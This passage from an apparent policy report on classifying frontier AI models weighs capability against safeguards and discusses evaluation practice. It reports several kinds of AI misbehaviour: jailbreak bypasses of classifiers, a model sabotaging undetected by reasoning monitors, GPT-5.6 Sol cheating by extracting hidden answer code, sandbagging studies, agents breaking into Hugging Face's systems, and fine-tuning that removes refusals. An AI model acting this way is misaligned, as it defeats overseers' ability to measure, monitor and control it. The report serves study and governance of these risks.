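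The dispute was about whether someone had broken Fable's safeguards, and accounts differ on how badly. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced version's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow method in which a user asks the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic adds that the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass.

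If Fox Business is right, Fable was effectively Mythos for anyone who knew the trick, but according to Anthropic, users gained nothing they could not get elsewhere. The underlying capability is the same in both accounts, which differ only on the configuration.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter did not mention any change for Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the government cared more about who had access than about filters, because the partners were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, whereas Fable was a mass-market product. Wingrove and Metz infer that officials were still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with Anthropic's limits.

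Four days later the government lifted the export controls on both versions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, according to the Free Press Journal. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that it also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations.

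The government treated Fable and Mythos differently from 26 to 30 June but then removed the export controls from both, so it would be an overstatement to say that it finally put them in separate legal categories. Anthropic had planned a narrow release for Mythos from the start, in consultation with the government. It is hard to tell how much of the later limit was the company's own choice, because the Commerce Department did not publish its letters. Officials do seem to have been judging a particular version, since Lutnick wrote publicly that the department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

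Anthropic kept the arrangement after the episode. On 1 September it released an updated model in the same two forms, which it describes in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### A Critical model on general sale

OpenAI's release of Astra shows even more clearly that a model's capability level is separate from the product released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra, which is classified as Critical, as the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but Daybreak Blue members were to get access for that work after the first testers.

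Refusal training is the first safeguard. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts or other methods designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse, OpenAI uses classifiers, stricter behaviour for accounts it considers risky, and monitoring that can stop a task partway through.

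OpenAI also tested both models without cyber safeguards blocking them. It gave them very hard exploit tasks and set up decoy targets to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

This test measured what the models tend to do without being asked, so Astra's good result does not count against the Critical designation. That designation is based on the exploits Astra built when testers asked for them, as a malicious user or someone who stole the model would.

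The test also can't show how well the classifiers in the released product work. To find that out, testers would need tasks in which the model does attempt attacks. They could run these with and without the classifiers and compare how many attacks succeed. Even then, the model might behave differently outside a simulation.

### Reasons to leave safeguards out of the classification

The first reason is that safeguards fail. Fable was on the market for three days before the government acted on a reported bypass. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects people to eventually find universal jailbreaks, which remove the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Before the release, a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that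 tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. If a model's category depended on its safeguards working, a single discovery could suddenly change that category.

Improving a model can also weaken a safeguard. Some of OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra controls this text better than Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI has not found that Astra normally behaves this way, but a monitor that worked on one model may not work as well on the next.

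Theft is a separate problem, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic admits that a highly capable state actor that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It does not believe that such actors currently prioritize this, but the possibility is still a reason to base security requirements on what the weights can do.

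Finally, a model can cause harm before it becomes a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, so the agents were evidently working without them. A rule based only on the version on sale would not cover a model during development, when OpenAI's Critical level first takes effect.

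### Reasons to count them

The main argument against classifying by capability alone is that harm depends on who can use an ability and for what. Mythos 5 can write exploits, but its users were vetted organisations trying to repair software. Giving the public the same ability without filters would be far more dangerous, even though the model would score the same on a capability test. A regulator that ignored this would treat the two releases alike, as the order of 12 June did. That order cut off hundreds of millions of people, by Anthropic's count, although more than 95% of Fable sessions had never triggered a fallback to the weaker model.

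Safeguards also burden developers, so incentives to build them matter. Anthropic says that many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and that keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks caused real difficulties with customers. Suppose a law banned the public release of every Critical model, whatever its safeguards. OpenAI could still offer Astra to vetted users, but raising refusals from 59% to 91.5% would not make a public release legal. The company would also have a reason to avoid the Critical label, for instance by testing less thoroughly or interpreting doubtful results generously.

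This objection is strongest when a category of models is banned. It is weaker when developers must instead secure the weights, investigate the risks and report incidents, because good safeguards can still help a developer's application to release the model. The objection is therefore more about the consequences of the classification than the classification itself.

### Capability for the class, safeguards for the permission

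One way to combine the two is to put the model in a class according to its capability, and then decide separately what each version of it may be used for. The class attaches to the weights and stays the same across versions. The permission attaches to a configuration and its users. The European Commission's refusal to count mitigations when it classifies a model, while accepting them towards the provider's duties, follows a similar division. The developers' releases fit it as well:

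| Version | Finding for the model | Safeguards | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | CB-1, not CB-2; cyber Tier 1 | Cyber, biology and chemistry classifiers on | General public |
| Fable 5 for biology research, as planned in June 2026 | Same | Biology and chemistry classifiers off, cyber on | Selected researchers |
| Mythos 5 in Project Glasswing | Same | Cyber safeguards off | Vetted defenders |
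| Astra, default version | Critical in cybersecurity | Refusals, classifiers and monitoring | General public |
| Astra through Daybreak Blue | Same | Fewer limits on cyber work | Vetted defenders |

The third Anthropic version shows a practical advantage of giving the model a fixed class. Two sets of safeguards that the company can switch on or off separately produce four combinations, and each new set doubles the number. Under a rule based only on configuration, a regulator would have to classify each combination from scratch. If the model's class is fixed, the regulator can rely on one capability finding and ask only whether the safeguards and the users justify a particular permission.

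Much then depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders makes the recommendation, so the company both set the safeguard requirement for Astra and judged that it had met it. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical designation on 1 September and released the model two days later. Most of the designation's effect came earlier, through restrictions on development from 7 August and delays to parts of the release. Outsiders can examine the documents, as the Centre for AI Security and Safety did for Anthropic in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, but that review assessed transparency and did not test the models. Government researchers did test Anthropic's safeguards. The Free Press Journal reports the company's statement that staff of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation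 found them "extraordinarily strong".

The compromise also requires measuring safeguards, which is hard to do with the existing figures. A block rate of over 99% against one known technique is weak evidence of how well safeguards would block an untried one. Companies and officials also need a common measure of how serious a bypass is, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about that in June. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, including a standard definition of a universal jailbreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

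Developers may pay less attention to a model's class once safeguards are in place. Anthropic acknowledges that when it has already implemented the necessary protections, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the answer matters less for its overall assessment. This saves effort as long as the protections work, but if they fail, officials need to know quickly what the model can do without them, and they will learn little from a label the company assigned by default.

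Such a rule should also state in advance what happens when a safeguard fails. A regulator could give the developer a deadline to repair it, restrict the affected version to vetted users in the meantime, and withdraw that version only if the bypass exposes abilities above a certain level. No such procedure existed in June 2026, so the government began with an order covering both versions and all foreign nationals, and worked out the exceptions afterwards. Fable was eventually fixed with a better classifier, which changed the conditions of its release without requiring a new finding about the model's capabilities.

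## How close does a test come to the most a model can do?

If a model's class doesn't change with its safeguards, the class depends heavily on the test used to assign it. A score is only a lower bound on evaluated capability. A model that completes a task without cheating or recalling a published answer has shown that it can do the task, but a model may fail only because the testers supplied poor tools, stopped the run too early or worded the instructions badly.

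A test can also miss an ability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack in 5% of independent attempts. Testers who make ten attempts have a 60% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one. After ten failures, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%.

### How testers raise the score

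The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a standard for elicitation. Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers of models with systemic risk can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, so it governs how they test models already in that class and does not decide which models enter it. Signatories commit to elicitation that is "at least state-of-the-art". At a minimum, they must match what likely misusers could do to elicit the model's abilities, and the tools and scaffolds that ordinary customers will use. In the formula *E(m, B)*, this defines the budget *B* by reference to an adversary but gives no figure for it.

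Testers usually begin by removing refusals, because a refused question counts as a failure even when the model could have answered correctly. Under the Code, evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. They also need engineers who check the results for refusals and software bugs that lowered the score.

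The next step is to choose tools and a scaffold, a choice that made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Signatories must test the model with tools and a scaffold that match the integrations they plan for it. These must also match the integrations they know of for similar models, unless they can rule out their own model being used that way.

Testers can then give the model more attempts and a larger computing budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of both at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task, and let each model submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they told it only that the answer had been saved. The table gives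 the average gains in points. The middle column shows the gain from raising the token budget from the usual published figure, or the top of the usual range, to the largest the researchers tried.

| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | +11.7 (1 million to 10 million) | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | +17.3 |
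| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | +14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | +14.2 |

The two gains can't be added together because they overlap, since extra answers use extra tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the spread between models was almost as large as the figure itself. Even so, a tester who used the usual token budget and accepted one answer would have underrated these models on every benchmark. In existing data from 71 cybersecurity exercises, which the researchers also examined, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

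Repeated attempts matter more outside a test if the user can recognise a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Someone attacking a computer can see from the target whether an exploit worked, but someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory to find out. Allowing the same number of attempts is therefore more realistic in a cybersecurity test than in a biology test.

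The Code requires signatories to provide enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. They must also allow enough time, and at least 20 business days is suitable in most cases. The Code does not set a number of attempts or tokens. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this part of the Code. The practices it records include flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts per question in some tests on weapons.

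Fine-tuning on the task goes further than the other steps because it changes the weights. Testers train the model on worked examples similar to the test questions, then measure it again. The Code lists fine-tuning among the available methods. Signatories have a duty to match what likely misusers could do, so they could hardly omit fine-tuning when those misusers have the weights and could do it themselves.

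Providers must describe their elicitation in a report to the EU's AI Office and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can read the samples to see whether a model failed at the problem or at operating a badly designed tool, which they couldn't tell from a percentage alone.

### One model with three time horizons

Even with better elicitation, evaluators must still decide how to score what the model does. METR (2026), a non-profit research group, faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run continuously.

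OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol, a "railfree" version and access to its unedited reasoning. In METR's harness, Sol cheated more often than any public model the group had tested. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving those attempts out raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven full-time working weeks.

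METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task by permitted means, while counting it as success assumes that Sol could have. Leaving out the cheating attempts assumes that they were typical of the rest. It also removed all the data for several long tasks that METR needed most, which explains the very wide interval.

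Suppose a law put every model with a time horizon of 16 hours or more in a higher category. The result would depend on the decision rule:

| Decision rule | Value compared with 16 hours | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate under METR's standard scoring | 11.3 hours | Lower |
| Upper end of the interval under the same scoring | 40 hours | Higher |
| Highest estimate under any scoring | Over 270 hours | Higher |

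If a law set the threshold at 16 hours without saying how to score cheating, whoever chose the scoring rule would decide Sol's category. If the threshold were 50 hours, the whole interval under standard scoring would fall below it, but the other two scoring rules would still put Sol above it. The treatment of cheating would then matter more than statistical uncertainty.

The rules sometimes agree. In an earlier evaluation, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Both the point estimate and the upper end of the range are below the 16-hour line. A careful rule is needed mainly for models near the line, whose developers have the most reason to argue about it.

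The rules also give developers different incentives. If the upper end of the interval decides the category, an imprecise test counts against the developer, who can avoid the higher category only by paying for more tasks and more runs. Using the point estimate doesn't reward precision in this way. If officials had to prove that even the lower end exceeded 16 hours, Sol would stay in the lower category whether cheating was counted as failure or left out, and a developer would benefit from a test too small to show that its model had passed the threshold.

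If the upper end is used, sparse data can put almost any model above the threshold. An upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, and nobody at METR suggests that Sol can do that. Taking the highest value under any scoring method is stricter still. It credits a model with solving software tasks when it has only found the answers, although finding them may show some skill at breaking into systems. A law using this rule would need a fixed list of permitted scoring methods, because otherwise one eccentric method could decide a model's category.

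METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and it did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places Sol below High, the next level down, for self-improvement, but at High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends partly on figures from the company whose model it was evaluating. A confidentiality agreement also required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

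### Models that hold back

So far we have assumed that the model is trying to score well. *Sandbagging* means performing below one's ability in a test, and it makes a low score even weaker evidence of what a model can't do. A developer could train a model to sandbag to avoid regulation, or a model could do it for some aim of its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, add that it could arise by accident. For instance, training that removes only open refusals might leave a model that answers every question, but some of them badly. A helpful-only version would then appear to show its full ability when it did not.

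*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell a test from real use. A model needs this ability to sandbag only in tests, but a model that has it may still do its best in them. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. These figures come from a single run and miss any awareness the model does not put into words.

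Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises both sides. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning about being tested, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers use "awareness" to mean different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares several measures of awareness across 37 open models and reports a significant correlation for only 1 of 15 pairs of measures, so a model can rank high on one measure and low on another.

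A model's awareness that it is being tested is a more direct problem when testers want to know what it tends to do than when they want to know what it can do. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains, a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation is real. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. In a capability test, the score is still valid if the model recognises the test and tries hard.

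### Can evaluators find hidden ability?

Taylor and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic studied this with a game between two teams. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a much weaker model unless a secret trigger was present. The organisers could use the trigger to confirm that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious.

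The blue team of three or four people had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the models were trained. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would have got two or three right on average. It flagged all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

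The blue team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so its total rose only to two correct out of five. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking task. Later analysis suggests that this training would probably have exposed Oak.

Training was much better at recovering ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct demonstration from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so the blue team could not treat every improvement as proof of sandbagging. This matters less for classification, because a regulator who wants to know *E* needs the score after training and does not have to establish why the earlier score was low. If an honest model improves after one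 example, someone misusing the model with the same access could get that improvement too.

Training on other kinds of task did not recover the hidden ability, so testers need correct examples from the test itself, and an outside evaluator needs permission to train the model. The researchers warn that deliberately locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without having been trained to. They used ten models, including those in a trial game, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Their red team could also train deception in directly, whereas real sandbagging might be easier to notice if the model reasoned about it in writing.

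Studies from 2026 have not produced a dependable way to detect models that underperform on purpose. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) adapts a method that clinicians use to detect patients who feign memory loss. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right. A score of 15 or lower would occur by luck only about 1% of the time, and suggests that the person knows the answers and avoids them. The researchers told small language models to underperform and looked for this pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the pattern appeared in none of the 12 experimental cells.

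Asking the model directly produces false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary Llama models with no known history of it. The larger model's answers falsely indicated sandbagging on 3 questions and the smaller model's on 6. Probes remain promising, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that their performance varies between models and that they generalise poorly across types of deception. For now, a clean result from any of these detectors is weak grounds for accepting a low score, and training access gives a regulator stronger evidence.

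### Safety margins and false alarms

Because a test can underestimate a model's ability for many reasons, a rule can set its working threshold below the level of ability that regulators fear. The difference is a safety margin. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way, and signatories of the European Commission's Code must include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. That margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that fail. Signatories choose its size and must justify their choice.

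To illustrate the trade-off, suppose regulators consider a model dangerous if it could score 80 or more with full elicitation. Their tests underestimate a model's full ability by 0 to 20 points, with every shortfall in that range equally likely. The table compares models with a full ability of 85, which are dangerous, with models at 75, which are not.

| Working threshold | Chance of flagging a model at 85 | Chance of flagging a model at 75 |
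|---|---|---|
| 80 (no margin) | 25% | 0% |
| 70 | 75% | 25% |
| 60 | 100% | 75% |

With no margin, the test misses three dangerous models in four. A margin of 20 points catches them all but also flags most of the harmless ones. The number of errors depends on how common dangerous models are. If developers release 20 models in a year and only two are at 85, a threshold of 60 flags both and, on average, 13 or 14 of the other 18. At 70, regulators would expect to miss one dangerous model every two years and raise four or five false alarms a year.

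Better elicitation reduces the margin a rule needs. If testers could halve the largest shortfall, from 20 points to 10, a threshold of 75 would flag every model capable of scoring 85 and almost none capable of only 75. Longer runs, more attempts and fine-tuning cost money, but false alarms do too, so a developer with a harmless model near the threshold would have good reason to pay for a more thorough test.

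How many false alarms a regulator can accept also depends on what an alarm triggers. Under the Code, providers run lighter tests at set points during a model's life and examine the model more deeply if the results warrant it. A false alarm from a light test then leads to some weeks of further work, which is tolerable even if it happens often. If crossing the working threshold instead barred a model from sale, a threshold of 60 in the example would block 13 or 14 harmless models a year.

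## How much can a model's capability change after the test?

A safety margin has to cover what people do to a model after testing. They can train it to do new things or to stop refusing requests, build better software around it, or let it compute for longer on each task. Published gains range from almost nothing to the equivalent of a training run dozens of times larger, and some of the largest gains require no change to the weights.

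### Four kinds of change

Training that adds abilities changes a model's weights, whether the developer or a downstream modifier does it. Training that removes refusals also changes the weights, but it mostly gives users access to abilities the model already had. If evaluators tested a helpful-only version, they already measured those abilities, so evaluated capability stays about the same.

Giving a model a better scaffold, a new tool, or more computation per task, whether for longer reasoning or for many attempts at one problem, does not change its weights. Checksums are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. By comparing checksums of the weights, an inspector could detect further training but not these other upgrades.

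Some techniques can change a model's behavior without changing its original weights file. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting a trained model. One is to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can run alongside the original ones, so the original file still matches its checksum. Another is activation steering, which changes the signals inside the network while it runs and can leave the stored weights untouched. Steering needs almost no computation, so a legal test based on the compute used for a modification may not cover it.

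Tools can also supply knowledge that a developer left out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A model without background knowledge might be worse at finding the right paper by itself, as people without training are, but nobody seems to have tested this in large models. Until someone does, a regulator should be wary of treating filtered training data as a lasting limit on what a model with web search can do.

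### Measuring a gain in training compute

A ten-point gain in mathematics is hard to compare with a ten-point gain in programming. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a higher score with an enhancement. Let *C′* be the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The gain is *C′/C*. If the enhanced model matches an unenhanced one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

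Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped as much as multiplying the training compute by more than 20 would have, but it used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

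| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of original training | Running cost, as a multiple | Changes the answering model's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | 1 | Yes |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Over 13 | About 0.01% | 1 | Yes |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 | No |
| LATS (an agent scaffold for programming) | Over 10 | None | About 80 | No |
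| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 | No |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | 1 | Yes |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost around $50 million, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. The table also shows that enhancements requiring no training tend to make each use of the model more expensive.

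A compute threshold can miss gains from enhancements. If a model trained with 4×10^24 FLOP receives an enhancement that uses 1% more compute and has a gain of 5, its recorded compute rises to 4.04×10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. On the benchmark in question, however, it performs like a model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP.

The words "on the benchmark in question" matter because extra training compute improves a model across many tasks, whereas learning to use a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their results from papers whose authors had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. A huge gain may also mean only that more training compute hardly helps with that task. For one set of mathematics results, their extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they treat as a sign that the method had failed. They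 also suspect that enhancements used together yield less than the product of their separate gains, so multiplying the rows of the table would probably overstate the combined effect. The individual figures are weak, but together they are decent evidence that cheap changes often improved performance as much as a several-fold increase in training compute.

### After reinforcement learning became a large part of training

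In 2023, an enhancement was usually a small addition to a finished model. That changed in 2024 with o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses the same measure to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute to match o1 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across several models and tests, Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training was equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 10, with a range from 1 to 100, while probably adding less than 20% to the compute actually used.

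The estimate depends on few data points and on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was developed from. The gain was also uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined.

Epoch AI could separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking for one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users could switch its "extended thinking" on or off without changing the weights. About half of the improvement came from this setting, which made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, and the rest came from training. Because the two effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is roughly threefold for each. A regulator who tested the model with the setting off could not have detected the difference from the weights.

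Developers have since put much more compute into this stage. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had focused on scaling post-training. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reports that Cursor, a programming software company, made Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning twentyfold on an unchanged base model, and used more compute for post-training than had gone into the base model. This is a secondhand account of the company's own statement, but if it is right, the old figure of 1% badly understates how far a developer may take a model between tests. The 1% figure may still be a fair guide to what most outsiders can afford.

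Over the same period, progress in the best models sped up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the top score on its combined index of benchmarks rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, but the timing alone can't establish how much of it they caused.

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning will not keep improving models at this rate. Using OpenAI's published benchmark results, he finds that matching the gain from 100 times more computation per answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Such increases were practical while developers were starting from a very low base, but he expects them to become impractical soon. If he is right, most later gains will come from longer reasoning when models are used, and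 a rule based on changes to the weights will miss a larger share of the change in capability.

### A developer attacks its own model

The studies so far measure benefits that developers wanted. A regulator also needs to know what capabilities a hostile, well-funded group could add to a model with *open weights*, meaning weights that anyone can download. OpenAI tried to measure this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025.

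Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with good engineers, data from the relevant field and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. They played that role using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning software and a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as they could in biology, using a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking exercises.

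They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below the High level of its Preparedness Framework. In biology they also compared it with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one internal test and scored lower on the rest. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using the browser. On one set of questions about biological threats, the version meant for release scored zero because it declined to answer.

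Cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly. The gain was within the margin of error, and scores stayed below those of o3. In simulated networks where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general faults, such as poor time management and abandoning good approaches too early, which narrow training on hacking does not fix. They also tried other training methods and extra attempts with a selection step, and none added more than four points. They estimate that an attacker with unlimited retries would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical against a copy of the software in a laboratory, but would be hard to hide on a live network.

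OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company then released the weights.

One such attempt is limited evidence, partly because OpenAI both wanted to release gpt-oss and judged whether it was safe to release. OpenAI did have technical advantages that a real attacker would lack, but Wallace and colleagues list several things they might have missed. Their dataset was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers have done better with ones that divide work among several agents. They also did not try restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training. But they found that gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI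 model trained on twice the share of such material, which suggests that the filtering made little difference.

The comparison with other open models is biased in the opposite direction, because the team fine-tuned only gpt-oss. The other three might also have scored higher after the same fine-tuning, so the release may have added even less to what attackers already had.

No one appears to have publicly repeated this experiment on an open-weight model from 2026. The small gains may be specific to gpt-oss, because it had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which perhaps left little room for an attacker to improve it. That would fit with the larger gains of 2023, when developers did less post-training themselves. But this is a conjecture from one model, and a newer model that starts closer to a threshold could cross it with a much smaller gain.

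### Twenty points without retraining

Scaffolds could still improve models that had already undergone heavy post-training. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built alone, with help from AI tools, around models he could access only through their developers' interfaces. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed.

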